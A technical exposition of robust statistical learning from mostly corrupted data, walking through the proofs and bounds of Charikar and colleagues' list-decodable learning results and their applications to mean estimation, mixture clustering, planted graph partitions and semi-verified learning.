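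|Σ c_i⟨Δ_i, w_i⟩| ≤ αnS·√tr(Y).

Applying this once to the vectors ŵ_i, and once to ŵ_avg, which fits in an ellipse of trace at most r², gives

Σ c_i (f_i(ŵ_avg) − f_i(ŵ_i)) ≤ αnS·(√tr(Ŷ) + r).

Estimating a Gaussian mean shows why the ellipse helps. If the vectors could be anywhere in the ball of radius r, each could point along its own noise, which has length about σ√d, and the sum would be about αn·σ√d·r. The inequality gives the same figure because the ball has trace dr². Confining the vectors to an ellipse of trace 6r²/α replaces the factor √d with √(6/α). In 10,000 dimensions with α = 0.1, the factor falls from 100 to about 7.7.

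We still have to compare the good losses with f̄. At every point on the segment from w* to ŵ_avg, the spread of the good gradients around ∇f̄ is at most S. The segment has length at most 2r, so applying the same inequality at each point and integrating along the segment adds an error of at most 2αnSr.

### Why the ellipse shrinks before the good losses run out

The statistical error contains tr(Ŷ), which the bad losses can inflate. So the proof has to show that reweighting brings the trace down to 6r²/α and leaves enough weight on the good losses.

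Suppose a fit has a larger trace. The consensus parameters from the previous section are another permitted solution. Because they give no fitted vector a weight above 2/(αn), they all lie in the ellipse

Ỹ = (2/(αn)) Σ_all ŵ_j ŵ_jᵀ,

which has a trace of at most 2r²/α, since each of the n vectors has length at most r. The fitted solution is at least as good as this one, so the scores z_i satisfy

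Σ_all c_i z_i ≥ λ·(tr(Ŷ) − 2r²/α).

At the limit of 6r²/α, the right-hand side is about 11.3·nSr/√α.

The good losses account for little of this total. As long as their weights add up to at least αn/2, ŵ_avg is available to each of them as a consensus parameter, so a good loss scores at most f_i(ŵ_avg) − f_i(ŵ_i). We already have a bound on the weighted sum of those differences. At the limit, the sum is at most 3.45·√α·nSr, which is 0.31α of the total score and below the α/2 that Charikar and colleagues need. For a wider ellipse the fraction is smaller still, because the lower bound on the total grows with the trace, while the bound for the good losses grows only with its square root.

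Reweighting takes c_i z_i/z_max from each loss, so at most a fraction α/2 of the weight removed in any round comes from the good losses. The total weight removed over all rounds is at most n, so the good losses lose at most αn/2 of their initial weight αn and keep at least αn/2. This bound also ensures that ŵ_avg is available in the next round. With 1,000 losses and α = 0.1, the good losses start with a total weight of 100 and keep at least 50, even if the algorithm removes all the others.

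### Adding up to 18

The table collects the errors at the moment the algorithm stops, when tr(Ŷ) is at most 6r²/α.

| Source of the error | Bound on the weighted sum, in units of √α·nSr |
|---|---|
| Admitting w* to the ellipse | √8, or 2.83 |
| Good vectors following their own noise | √6 + √α, at most 3.45 |
| Difference between the good sample and f̄ | 2√α, at most 2 |

The total is at most 8.28, which Charikar and colleagues round up to 9. Dividing 9√α·nSr by the remaining good weight, at least αn/2, gives 18·Sr/√α. Keeping the terms separate gives a tighter bound, (10.6/√α + 6)·Sr. At α = 0.01, this is 112·Sr instead of 180·Sr. The factor 1/√α is the one that the search over stable sets produced.

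Actual errors can be far smaller than the guaranteed bound. In the example above without any bad losses, the penalty keeps the good vectors at 0.93e₀, where the excess loss is 0.003, compared with the guaranteed bound of 0.25.

### From the average to nearly every good loss

The proof bounds sums over all the good losses, and a small sum could still hide large errors on a few of them. The local Hölder inequality (Lemma 5.1) rules this out for any group that is not too small. Take weights b_i between 0 and 1 on the good losses that add up to at least δαn. For any vectors w_i in the ellipse Y,

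|Σ b_i⟨w_i, Δ_i⟩| ≤ (Σ b_i)·S_δ·√tr(Y),

where S_δ is again the largest gradient spread within any share δ or more of the good losses.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of the left-hand side by (Σ b_i)·Σ b_i⟨w_i, Δ_i⟩². Because w_i lies in the ellipse, ⟨w_i, Δ_i⟩² is at most Δ_iᵀYΔ_i. Along each axis of the ellipse, the weighted average of the squared deviations is at most S_δ², so the weighted average of Δ_iᵀYΔ_i is at most S_δ²·tr(Y), and taking the square root gives the inequality.

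The bound on groups also limits how many single losses can exceed it. The good losses for which ⟨w_i, Δ_i⟩ exceeds S_δ·√tr(Y) have an average above the bound, so they must make up less than a share δ.

The ordinary Hölder inequality bounds the average error over a group of 1% of the good losses by 100·S√tr(Y), since the group might account for the whole sum. The local version bounds it by S_0.01·√tr(Y), which is at most 10·S√tr(Y) because S_δ is never more than S/√δ, up to rounding. So the bound on the share of good losses whose error exceeds t times the typical size falls like 1/t² instead of 1/t.

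Thin tails improve this further. In a very large Gaussian sample, the most extreme one per cent of points in a given direction have a root-mean-square deviation of 2.9σ, so S_0.01 is about 2.9σ. Charikar and colleagues show that S_δ is of order σ√log(2/δ) whenever the gradients vary smoothly with w and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The share of large errors then falls like exp(−Ct²) for some constant C, whatever the adversary does. This result requires on the order of d/(δα) points, up to logarithmic factors, which at δ = 0.01 is a hundred times as many as a bound on S alone requires.

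In terms of losses, f_i(ŵ_avg) − f_i(ŵ_i) is at most of order S_δ·r/√α for all but a share δ of the good losses. The same method compares ŵ_avg with w*. On any group that makes up at least a share δ of the good losses, the average of f_i(ŵ_avg) − f_i(w*) is at most

18·Sr/√α + 2S_δ·r.

For example, if five per cent of the good data come from a distinct subpopulation, the program cannot achieve its low average loss by fitting that subpopulation much worse than w* does, although w* may also fit it badly.

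### Why a buffer spares the good losses

This concentration also explains why subtracting the buffer τ from every score protects the good losses. We choose τ large enough that any group of good losses with total weight δαn or more has an average score of at most τ. The good losses that score above τ therefore have total weight below δαn. Padding that group with other good losses until its weight reaches δαn shows that its scores add up to at most δαn·τ.

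When the ellipse is wide enough, the scores of all n losses still add up to at least 2nτ after the subtraction. At most a fraction δα/2 of the removed weight then comes from good losses. The whole run therefore removes at most δαn/2 of the good losses' weight, or a fraction δ/2 of their original total. With 10,000 good losses and δ = 0.01, it removes at most 50 units of their weight, whereas the original rule could remove up to 5,000.

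The printed proof needs two small repairs. The formula for τ omits the term 2λr²/(αn), which the concentration bound includes, and the penalty λ has to use S_δ instead of S. Neither repair changes the order of τ. With both repairs, the trace limit of 35r²/α still works for α up to about 0.7, and 37r²/α works for every α.

### What the bound says about a mean

For the loss ½‖w − x_i‖², the excess loss is half the squared distance to the mean μ. With σ = 1, α = ¼ and enough data for S to be close to 1, the theorem puts ŵ_avg within √(72r) of μ:

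| Radius r | Guaranteed distance of ŵ_avg from μ | Guaranteed distance of w = 0 from μ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 84.9 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 268 | 1,000 |

At r = 10 the bound is vacuous, because no two points in the ball are more than 20 apart. The bound improves on the answer w = 0 only when r exceeds 72.

A second benchmark is the distance from a single good data point to the mean, which is typically √d. In a million dimensions that distance is 1,000, so the guaranteed bound of 268 at r = 1,000 is an improvement. In 10,000 dimensions the distance is 100, which is smaller than the bound. The bound beats both benchmarks only when r is between 72 and d/72, which is impossible below about 5,200 dimensions. For general α, the required dimension is 1,296/α. The main weakness here is that the bound grows with r, and the clustering method in the next section removes this growth for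 strongly convex losses.

Charikar and colleagues give another example in which the bound works. A data point is a list of d independent bits, where bit j equals 1 with probability p_j. The parameter is a list of estimated probabilities, and the loss is minus the log-likelihood, so the excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimate from the truth. If all the true and estimated probabilities lie between ¼ and ¾, S is at most 8/3 in a large sample, however many bits there are. The radius, measured from the point where every estimate is ½, is √d/4, so the theorem's bound is 12·√(d/α). If every p_j is ¼ or ¾, estimating ½ for every bit gives an excess loss of 0.131d. The theorem's bound is smaller than this once d exceeds roughly 8,400/α, and the guaranteed error per bit shrinks like 1/√d as d grows.

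### Losses for which the bound is empty

A quick check on the theorem is to look at the gradient of f̄ at w = 0. By convexity, w = 0 has an excess loss of at most r·‖∇f̄(0)‖. The theorem can only improve on this if

‖∇f̄(0)‖ > 18·S/√α.

The average of the good gradients at zero must therefore be many times larger than their spread. In mean estimation, this holds when μ is far from zero.

Logistic regression fails the check. In the first section's example, with Gaussian features and exact labels, the gradient of a loss at w = 0 is −y_i x_i/2. These gradients average to a vector of length 0.40, and their spread is ½ in every direction at right angles to the true rule. The theorem's bound is therefore at least 9r/√α, while the excess loss at w = 0 is at most 0.40r. For every r and α, the bound is more than 22 times the excess loss at w = 0, so it is too large to be informative, and more data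 do not help.

The bound is also too weak to be useful for linear regression with standard Gaussian features. The excess loss at w = 0 is exactly ‖w*‖². Even without noise, the gradients at zero have a standard deviation of 2.83·‖w*‖ along w*, so the bound is at least 50‖w*‖². The theorem holds in both cases, but a learner who ignores the data has a better guarantee.

### An error that remains without an adversary

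As α approaches 1, the corrupted fraction disappears, but the bound only falls to 18·Sr. The program itself also has an error that does not vanish. Suppose that α = 1, the data are Gaussian, and the mean has length r = 100σ. With a large sample, the fitted vectors essentially all coincide at a point t along the direction of the mean, where t minimises

(n/2)(r − t)² + λt².

Since λ = √8·nσ/r, the solution is t = 94.6σ. The penalty moves the solution about 5.4σ towards zero, and more data do not reduce this error because λ grows in proportion to n. The ordinary average of the same points has an error of about σ√(d/n), which tends to zero as n grows.

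The spread S causes this. When all the losses share one parameter, the deviations of their gradients largely cancel, and the remainder shrinks as the sample grows. But the program gives each loss its own vector, which could line up with that loss's deviation, so the penalty must be strong enough to prevent this even when no losses are corrupted.

Charikar and colleagues point out that two earlier methods for a corrupted minority have errors that vanish with ε, one in proportion to √ε and the other, for Gaussian data, almost in proportion to ε. Neither method works when α is ½ or less, and Charikar and colleagues left open whether a single algorithm could cover both situations. Their program shares its low accuracy with other list-decodable algorithms. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) describes the lists produced by previous algorithms as low-accuracy in general, and examines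 the statistical and computational limits on improving them.

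## Strongly convex losses: clustering down to a short list of answers

Theorem 4.1 gives the learner an ellipse and an error bound that grows with the radius r. When the good losses are strongly convex at rate κ, Algorithm 4 of Charikar and colleagues' 2017 paper runs the program repeatedly in smaller and smaller balls. It returns a short list of parameters, with an error bound that does not involve r.

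### Nearly every good vector lies near w*

The learner cannot compute ŵ_avg, so it cannot centre a smaller ball there. But under strong convexity, most of the individual good vectors are also close to w*. The inequality used in the proof of Theorem 4.1 gains a term:

f_i(ŵ_avg) − f_i(ŵ_i) ≤ ⟨∇f_i(ŵ_avg), ŵ_avg − ŵ_i⟩ − (κ/2)‖ŵ_i − ŵ_avg‖².

As before, the left-hand side is never negative, so the squared distance from ŵ_i to ŵ_avg is at most 2/κ times the inner product. By the local Hölder inequality, the average of these inner products over any group with at least a share δ of the good losses is at most of order S_δ·r/√α. Since ŵ_avg is itself close to w*, this leads to Proposition 6.2: for some constant C and every ω ≥ 1,

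‖ŵ_i − w*‖² ≤ C·ω·r·S_δ/(κ√α)

for all but δαn/ω² of the good losses.

Let s = S_δ/(κ√α). Ignoring constants, the distance is √(r·s), the geometric mean of r and s. If r = 10,000·s, most good vectors lie within 100·s of w*, and a second run in a ball of that radius would bring them within 10·s. The learner still has to find the right ball, and the bad losses also have fitted vectors, which can lie anywhere, including around the good ones.

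### Random partitions that keep a tight group together

Ideally, the learner would split the fitted vectors into small pieces, with all the good vectors in one of them. Sum-of-norms clustering can do this only if wide gaps separate the clusters, and an adversary can fill any gap. Charikar and colleagues instead use padded decompositions, which Fakcharoenphol and colleagues developed in 2003 for embedding one metric space in another. A padded decomposition is a random partition into pieces of limited diameter that, with a chosen probability, keeps a given tight group together.

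Suppose the good vectors are all within r of w*, so that any two of them are at most τ = 2r apart. The learner makes a partition as follows:

1. Choose a whole number h at random between 2 and some maximum.
2. Choose one of the n vectors at random, and put all the remaining vectors within hτ of it into one piece.
3. Repeat step 2, with the same h, until no vectors remain.

If the group contains a tenth of the vectors, a maximum of h = 20 is enough to keep it in one piece with probability at least 7/8. Let N(h) be the number of vectors within hτ of at least one member of the group. A piece can contain a member only if its centre is one of these N(h) vectors. If its centre is one of the N(h − 1) vectors within (h − 1)τ of a member, the piece contains the whole group, because the members are at most τ apart. The first piece to contain any member therefore contains the whole group with probability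 at least N(h − 1)/N(h).

The adversary can make this ratio small only by placing many vectors in the next shell out. But N(1) is at least n/10 and N(20) is at most n, so N can grow at most tenfold over the 19 steps, or about 12.9 per cent per step on geometric average. The average ratio is therefore at least 1/1.129, or about 0.886, wherever the bad vectors are.

However, the pieces can be wide. At h = 20, a piece has a radius of 40r. In general the radius is of order r·log(2/α), which adds a logarithm to the later bounds.

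### How the radius halves

For each piece of a partition, the learner reruns the semidefinite program with parameters restricted to a ball around that piece. The ball extends a distance r beyond the piece, so it contains w* if the piece contains the good vectors. The learner then uses the output to assign new vectors to the losses in that piece.

One partition in eight may split the good group, so the learner makes many partitions and takes a vote. With high probability, at least three-quarters of them keep the group together, and nearly every good loss then gets a vector within r/6 of w* in at least five-eighths of the partitions. These accurate vectors are within r/3 of one another. For each loss, the learner chooses a candidate vector within r/3 of at least half of that loss's candidates, and leaves the loss unassigned if there is none. Since a half and five-eighths add up to more than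 one, at least one of the candidates near the chosen vector is accurate for nearly every good loss. The chosen vector is therefore within r/2 of w*, and the next round starts with this halved radius.

Halving r works as long as r is above a constant times s·log(2/α). Below that, Proposition 6.2 no longer guarantees that the new vectors are within r/6 of w*. With the constant set to 1, α = 0.1 and S_δ/κ = 1, this threshold is about 9.5. Reaching it takes 7 rounds from r = 1,000 and 17 from r = 1,000,000.

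The learner can also lose track of a few good loss functions in each round. Their number is proportional to 1/r², and the radius r halves each round, so the number quadruples from one round to the next. The numbers therefore form a geometric series, which adds up to at most two-thirds of δαn. This argument would not apply if the learner jumped straight to the radius √(r·s) suggested by Proposition 6.2.

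Charikar and colleagues use 112·log(t(t + 1)/p) partitions in round t, where p is the allowed failure probability. At p = 0.01, that is about 590 partitions in the first round and 1,040 in the tenth. The algorithm must run the semidefinite program for every piece of each partition, so it takes polynomial time but is far too slow for large problems.

### The final list

When the halving stops, the learner chooses centres greedily from the fitted vectors. Let r_final be a constant times s·√log(2/α). A vector can be a centre if at least (1 − δ)αn fitted vectors lie within 2r_final of it, and it is more than 4r_final from every centre already chosen. The balls of radius 2r_final around the centres don't overlap, so there are at most 1/((1 − δ)α) centres. Nearly all the good vectors are within r_final of w*. Each of these has enough neighbours to be a centre, so it is either chosen or within 4r_final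 of a chosen centre. Some centre is therefore within 5r_final of w*.

This is Theorem 6.1, which also states that all but a share δ of the good losses have fitted vectors within order r_final of w*. Since S_δ is at most of order S/√δ, it implies Theorem 2.3. For any δ up to ½, the learner can produce at most 1/((1 − δ)α) candidates, one of which satisfies

‖ŵ_j − w*‖ ≤ C·(S/κ)·√(log(2/α)/(αδ)).

A smaller slack δ shortens the list but loosens the error bound. At α = 0.1, δ = ½ allows up to 20 candidates, while δ = 0.05 allows at most 10 but makes the error bound 3.2 times larger. The list contains a single answer whenever (1 − δ)α is above one half, which requires a majority of the loss functions to be good.

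For a Gaussian mean with σ = 1 and α = ¼, Theorem 4.1 bounds the distance from ŵ_avg to the mean by 268 when r = 1,000. With δ = ½, the new bound is about 4.1 times a constant for any radius. The 2017 paper does not give the constant.

The square root over the logarithm seems to come from a mistake in the printed proof. The proof assumes the last fit takes place in a ball of radius r, but after a random partition the ball's radius is of order r·log(2/α). With the larger radius, the same argument gives log(2/α) instead of its square root. At α = 0.01, this increases the bound by a factor of 2.3. The bounds below are as Charikar and colleagues state them.

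### Means when only the variance is bounded

The theorem suits mean estimation because the loss ½‖w − x_i‖² has κ = 1. If the good distribution has variance at most σ² in every direction and n is at least d/α, Corollary 2.5 gives a list of order 1/α candidates, one of which is within order σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the mean. The probability of failure is exponentially small in αn. If α is at least 0.51, one candidate is enough.

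For a heavy-tailed distribution, S is hard to bound. Suppose each good point is √d times a random coordinate axis, with a random sign. The mean is zero and the variance is 1 in every direction. Among 10,000 such points in 10,000 dimensions, the most crowded axis typically has six or seven, and the largest eigenvalue of the sample's second-moment matrix equals that number. This eigenvalue grows slowly with the dimension. But if we keep only one point on each occupied axis, about 6,300 points remain, and the largest eigenvalue falls to about 1.6.

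The bound of √24·σ on the spread of some half of the samples, mentioned in the first section, comes from Proposition 1.1 of the 2017 paper. Given n ≥ d samples, it holds for some subset J with probability at least 1 − exp(−n/64). In terms of eigenvalues, the bound is 24σ². A more general version keeps a share 1 − δ of the samples, with a bound of

(4σ²/δ)·(1 + d/((1 − δ)n)).

At δ = ½, this equals 24σ² when n = d and 9.6σ² when n = 10d.

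The proof adapts a method that Batson, Spielman and Srivastava developed for thinning out graphs. We assume μ = 0 and go through the samples one at a time, keeping a matrix M, which starts at zero, and a barrier c, which starts at 4σ²d. Accepting a sample x adds δxxᵀ to M and raises c by 4σ². We accept x only if, after this update, every eigenvalue λ of M is below c and the sum of 1/(c − λ) over all the eigenvalues is at most its starting value, 1/(4σ²). This sum becomes very large when any eigenvalue gets close to c, so the rule rejects samples that would stretch M too far in one direction.

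A sample x passes if a certain quantity, which averages at most ½, is at most 1/δ, so by Markov's inequality each sample fails with probability at most δ/2. At the end, every eigenvalue of M is below 4σ²(d + |J|), and dividing by δ|J| gives the bound. The selection happens only in the analysis, since the learner knows neither μ nor the good samples.

When the good points are a majority, two methods from 2016 are natural rivals, one by Lai and colleagues and one by Diakonikolas and colleagues. Charikar and colleagues compare the three at α = ¾:

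| Method | Assumption about the good data | Samples | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Bounded fourth moments | order d | σ√log d |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Gaussian | order d³ | σ |
| Algorithm 4 | Bounded variance | order d | σ |

In 10,000 dimensions, d³ is 10¹² and √log d is about 3, so the advantage in sample size over the second method is much larger than the advantage in accuracy over the first. Both methods are more accurate than this one when α is close to 1. The second also estimates the covariance, which helps when the data vary much more in some directions than in others.

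### Mixtures among arbitrary points

In a mixture, each point comes from one of k distributions with different means. The learner can treat any one component as the good data and all the other points as bad. The algorithm works with any α no larger than the true share of good data, so setting α to the share of the smallest component lets one run cover all the components. The learner then assigns each data point to the candidate nearest that point's fitted vector.

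Corollary 2.6 says that, for all but a share δ of each component's points, the assigned candidate lies within order

(σ/δ)·√(log(2/α)/α)

of the component's mean. Two components whose means are several times further apart than this rarely share a candidate. At α = 0.1 and δ = ½ the expression is about 11σ, times an unknown constant, in any dimension. Unlike the separation that sum-of-norms clustering requires, it does not grow with the diameter of the clusters.

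The other points may be arbitrary. For example, ten components could each supply 5 per cent of a dataset and an adversary the remaining half. Earlier guarantees of this type, such as one by Awasthi and Sheffet, allowed the adversary only about a 1/k share of the data. Charikar and colleagues cite results in which the best efficient methods for clean data need a separation of about σ√k. Their own method needs the same separation, up to logarithmic factors, when the smallest component has a share of order 1/k.

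The output may split one component among several candidates. Some splitting is unavoidable because an adversary can place a fake cluster right next to a real one, and the learner must then either merge the two or risk splitting the real one.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, criticise the 2017 result for needing components with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and for returning more than k clusters. The first criticism matches the wording in the 2017 paper's section of proofs, but the main text and the argument in the proof assume only bounded variance. The second does not apply with k equal components and δ below 1/(k + 1), since the list then has at most k members, but the factor 1/δ makes the required separation larger by a factor of order k. For components with Gaussian-like tails, √log(2/δ)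 replaces 1/δ, so getting k clusters requires only slightly more separation. The criticisms are therefore fair in combination, because the 2017 method does not produce exactly k clusters for heavy-tailed components at a separation near σ√k.

The 2021 algorithm correctly clusters 99 per cent of the points from k equal components with bounded variance at a separation of σ√k, up to logarithms. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the older methods behind the σ√k benchmark need a separation of order kσ for such components. At k = 100, that is 100σ instead of 10σ. They also estimate a mean from mostly corrupted data in time n^(1+c)·d, for any fixed c > 0, with order 1/α candidates and an error of order σ·log(1/α)/√α.

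The fastest earlier methods for both tasks first projected the data onto about k (or 1/α) leading directions, which took time of order ndk. The 2021 algorithm projects onto one direction at a time and so avoids the factor k, which matters for image collections with hundreds or thousands of classes. But the clustering guarantee holds only when the fraction of outliers is at most proportional to the size of the smallest component. With more outliers than that, the outliers could look like another component, and k clusters would no longer be enough.

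All these results measure separation against the largest spread of any component, which can be stricter than necessary. Suppose that one component has σ = 1, and two others, far away from it, are each concentrated almost at a point and lie 0.1 apart. The three do not overlap, but these results require every pair of means to be more than 1 apart. *Clustering Mixtures of Bounded Covariance Distributions Under Optimal Separation* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the means of components i and j be at least a large constant times (σ_i + σ_j)/√α apart. For components of roughly equal size, its polynomial-time algorithm returns exactly k sets, each with about 95 per cent overlap with its component.

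When cluster sizes differ, the correct clustering may be impossible to determine even without an adversary. In an example from the 2023 paper, the data are four equally frequent points in two distant pairs. If the learner knows that k = 3 and α = ¼, one pair must be a single component and the other must be two, but the learner cannot tell which from the data. The algorithm therefore returns a refinement, a list of between k and order 1/α sets that somebody with the missing information could merge into the true clusters. It first uses list-decodable mean estimation to produce a list of candidate means. A convex program then tests whether enough data points could plausibly form a cluster around each candidate.

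Components with thinner tails can be clustered at separations well below σ√k. Charikar and colleagues pointed out that improving on the factor 1/√α would beat the best efficient clustering results of the time. Later methods did so using higher moments, which requires more data and computation.

### Planted partitions in graphs

The last application is finding communities in a network where some members behave arbitrarily. The network is a directed graph with n vertices and disjoint groups I_1, …, I_k. A vertex in a group links to each member of its own group with probability a/n and to every other vertex with a lower probability b/n. The adversary chooses the outgoing links of vertices outside the groups but cannot change the links from group members. Here α is the share of vertices in the smallest group.

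Each vertex's row of zeros and ones in the table of links is a data point. Rows from the same group have the same distribution, so finding the groups becomes a problem of estimating means. The mean for group I_i is a/n in the positions of its members and b/n elsewhere. For each candidate mean, the learner selects the positions where the value is at least (a + b)/(2n), which is halfway between a/n and b/n.

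Corollary 2.7 bounds the number of errors. The variance of a row in any direction is at most a/n. The dimension is also n, so the smallest group supplies only αn samples for n dimensions, and the general subset result gives S² of order a/(αn). By Theorem 6.1, the squared error of the best candidate is then at most of order

a·log(2/α)/(α²n).

Each misplaced vertex contributes at least (a − b)²/(4n²) to this squared error. The number of misplaced vertices is therefore at most of order n·a·log(2/α)/(α²(a − b)²). This is useful only if it is below αn, the size of the smallest group, which requires

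(a − b)²/a ≫ log(2/α)/α³.

One factor of 1/α arises whenever the majority is corrupted, another comes from having few samples relative to the number of dimensions, and the third comes from requiring fewer errors than the group has members. If b is half of a, the number of links per vertex has to grow like log(1/α)/α³. For uncorrupted graphs, the best efficient methods that Charikar and colleagues cite, by Abbe and Sandon, need about 1/α² links per vertex.

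The required number of links does not grow with n, because of the subset result. In a sparse graph, a few vertices have unusually many links, and they inflate the largest eigenvalue by a factor that grows with the size of the graph, which can make ordinary spectral methods fail. Counting these vertices as bad removes the problem from the analysis without changing the algorithm.

In *Resilience*, Steinhardt and colleagues showed that one of the three factors of 1/α is unnecessary if running time doesn't matter. They measure the distance between rows by the sum of the αn largest coordinate differences, which suits identifying a set of αn vertices. An exponential-time search for resilient sets then succeeds, with probability at least α/2, once (a − b)²/a is well above log(2/α)/α². Up to the logarithm, this equals the Kesten–Stigum threshold, the conjectured limit for efficient recovery in graphs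 without an adversary. At α = 0.1, ignoring constants, (a − b)²/a has to exceed about 3,000 for Algorithm 4 and 300 for the exponential search, while the Kesten–Stigum threshold is about 100. They conjecture that no method can improve on the order of their bound, and cite a nearly matching lower bound for one choice of a and b.

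## Choosing the answer with a few verified data points

For strongly convex losses, the methods so far give the learner a short list of parameters without identifying which one is good. For other convex losses, they give an ellipse that contains a good parameter. In the semi-verified model, the learner also has a few data points that are known to come from the distribution of interest p*. The name refers to semi-supervised learning, where a learner combines many unlabelled examples with a few labelled ones.

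### Picking from a list

Suppose a list of m candidate means contains one, μ̂, within Δ of the true mean μ. The learner averages k verified points and returns the candidate nearest to that average.

To see why this works in high dimensions, compare μ̂ with a candidate at least 4Δ away from it. The average is nearer to μ̂ if it falls on μ̂'s side of the midpoint, measured along the line that joins the two candidates. The true mean is on that side by at least 2Δ − Δ = Δ. Only the noise along this one line can cause a mistake, and its standard deviation is σ/√k in any dimension. For Gaussian data, each comparison therefore goes wrong with probability at most exp(−kΔ²/(2σ²)), so all of them are correct with probability at least 1 − p if

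k ≥ 2(σ²/Δ²)·ln(m/p).

The returned candidate is then within 4Δ of μ̂, and so within 5Δ of μ. This is essentially the selection step in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, and it confirms the estimate by Charikar and colleagues that order log m verified points are enough. With Δ = σ/2 and p = 0.01, the formula gives 93 points for 1,000 candidates and 148 for a million. If the data have heavier tails, the learner can split the verified points into groups and decide each comparison by a majority vote of the groups' averages. The number of points needed still grows as log m.

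One verified point is enough to choose from a coarse list. At α = 0.1, the exponential-time search over stable sets returned at most 19 candidates, one of them within about 9σ of the mean. A comparison between candidates would go wrong only if the verified point deviated from the mean by 9σ along a single line, so one Gaussian point is almost certainly enough to pick a candidate within 45σ of the mean. Without the untrusted data, reaching 45σ would take about 500 verified points in a million dimensions, but only five in 10,000 dimensions.

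The verified points only choose between candidates, so a more accurate answer requires a more accurate list, which the next section takes up.

### Guessing which points are good

The reverse conversion, described in the first section, replaces the verified points with random untrusted ones. Suppose a method needs k = 3 verified points and succeeds at least half of the time when it has them. At α = 0.1, each run on a random triple gives an accurate answer with probability at least about 1/2,000. A list of 2,000 such answers contains an accurate one with probability 63 per cent, and a list of 9,200 with probability 99 per cent.

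In general the list needs on the order of (1/α)^k answers. At k = 10, that is tens of billions, so the conversion is practical only for very small k. It is still useful in proofs, and the lower bound in an earlier section on the number of verified points relies on it.

Choosing from a list of (1/α)^k answers takes about k·log(1/α) verified points. Converting a semi-verified method into a list and back therefore multiplies the number of verified points by only about log(1/α), but the running time can grow enormously.

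### One verified point and an ellipse

When the losses are not strongly convex, the learner has to choose from infinitely many parameters in an ellipse. Lemma 2.4 of the 2017 paper shows that one verified data point can be enough to make this choice. The lemma applies to losses of the form f(w) = φ(⟨w, x⟩), where φ is 1-Lipschitz (its value never changes by more than its argument does). The linear loss −⟨w, x⟩ has this form, and so does the logistic loss if x stands for the features multiplied by the label. The squared loss does not qualify, because its slope has no upper limit.

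The learner draws one verified x and returns ŵ, the parameter in the ellipse with the smallest loss on x. Suppose that the q-th moments of x around its mean are at most σ_q^q in every direction, for some q ≥ 2. Then, for some constant C,

f̄(ŵ) − f̄(w*) ≤ C·(S + tσ_q)·r/√α

except with probability t^(−q).

The proof compares ŵ with ŵ_avg, the average of the good vectors, which lies in the ellipse and which Theorem 4.1 shows to be good. Let D be the largest difference between f(w) and f̄(w) anywhere in the ellipse. On the verified point, ŵ has no greater loss than ŵ_avg. Switching from f to f̄ changes each of the two losses by at most D, so

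f̄(ŵ) ≤ f̄(ŵ_avg) + 2D.

To bound D, let x′ be another draw from p*. Since φ is 1-Lipschitz, |f(w) − f̄(w)| is at most the root-mean-square value of ⟨w, x − x′⟩ over the possible x′. For any w in the ellipse Y and any vector v, ⟨w, v⟩² is at most vᵀYv. For q = 2, averaging over x as well bounds the mean of D² by 2σ_2²·tr(Y). A similar calculation for larger q bounds the mean of D^q by (σ_q√(2tr(Y)))^q, so by Markov's inequality D exceeds tσ_q√(2tr(Y)) with probability at most t^(−q). Since tr(Y) is at most 6r²/α, the excess loss is at most (18S + 6.9tσ_q)·r/√α.

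Using higher moments lets the learner reach a small failure probability with a smaller tσ_q. To fail at most one per cent of the time, the learner needs t = 10 if it knows only the variance, so tσ_q is 10σ. For Gaussian data it can use q = 8, where t is 1.8 and σ_8 is 1.8σ, which reduces tσ_q to about 3.2σ.

The lemma holds because the ellipse is small. If the parameter could be anywhere in the ball, it could align with the noise in a data point, as in the proof of Theorem 4.1, and D would be about rσ√d. An ellipse with trace 6r²/α has only a few long axes, and the noise in a fresh data point is unlikely to align with them. The ellipse therefore gives a factor of r/√α, where the whole ball would give r√d. With α = 0.1 and a million dimensions, these factors are about 3r and 1,000r.

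In this argument, the ellipse is fixed before the verified point x is drawn. An adversary who already knew x could submit steep losses that pull towards a vector of length r along x − μ. That adds only about r² to the trace but makes D as large as it was for the whole ball. The learner should therefore keep the verified point secret until the untrusted dataset is final, as the manager in the crowdsourcing problem did by rating items after everyone else.

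How much verified data this saves depends on the dimension. For linear losses and a large sample with S close to σ, the average excess loss is at most about 23σr/√α. With k verified points and no untrusted data, a learner searching the whole ball has a bound of 2σr√(d/k). The two bounds are equal when k is about αd/131. At α = 0.1, one verified point plus the untrusted data gives the same guarantee as about 760 verified points alone when d is a million, but only eight when d is 10,000. For logistic regression with Gaussian features, the verified point does not help, because the term 18Sr/√α is already larger than the excess loss at w = 0.

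### Fitting a probability distribution

Charikar and colleagues apply the same idea to density estimation. An exponential family is a set of distributions with densities

p_θ(x) = exp(⟨θ, ψ(x)⟩ − A(θ)),

where ψ(x) is a vector of d statistics of the data point, θ is the parameter and A(θ) makes the total probability 1. Gaussians and lists of independent bits are examples. The loss is −log p_θ(x) = A(θ) − ⟨θ, ψ(x)⟩, and the excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best distribution in the family to the fitted one.

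The function A may be complicated, but it is the same for every data point. It therefore cancels when we subtract the gradient of f̄ from the gradient of a single loss, leaving the mean of ψ(x) minus ψ(x) itself. If ψ(x) has variance at most σ² in every direction and n is at least d/α, then some subset containing half of the good points has a spread S of order σ. The learner then minimises A(θ) − ⟨θ, ψ(x)⟩ over the ellipse for one verified x. Corollary 9.4 shows that the expected divergence is at most of order σr/√α.

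The printed proof compares the result with the best parameter θ*, which may lie outside the ellipse. One can repair the proof by comparing the result with the average of the good vectors instead and then adding the bound from Theorem 4.1. This does not change the order of the final bound.

The earlier example of independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability ¼ or ¾, shows the gain. With estimates limited to that range, choosing ½ for every bit gave a divergence of 0.131 per bit. Now suppose there are a million bits and α = 0.1. Fitting a single verified list alone is slightly worse, at 0.137 per bit on average, because the learner estimates ¾ wherever it sees a 1 and is wrong a quarter of the time. With the ellipse from a large untrusted dataset, the guarantee is about 0.034 per bit.

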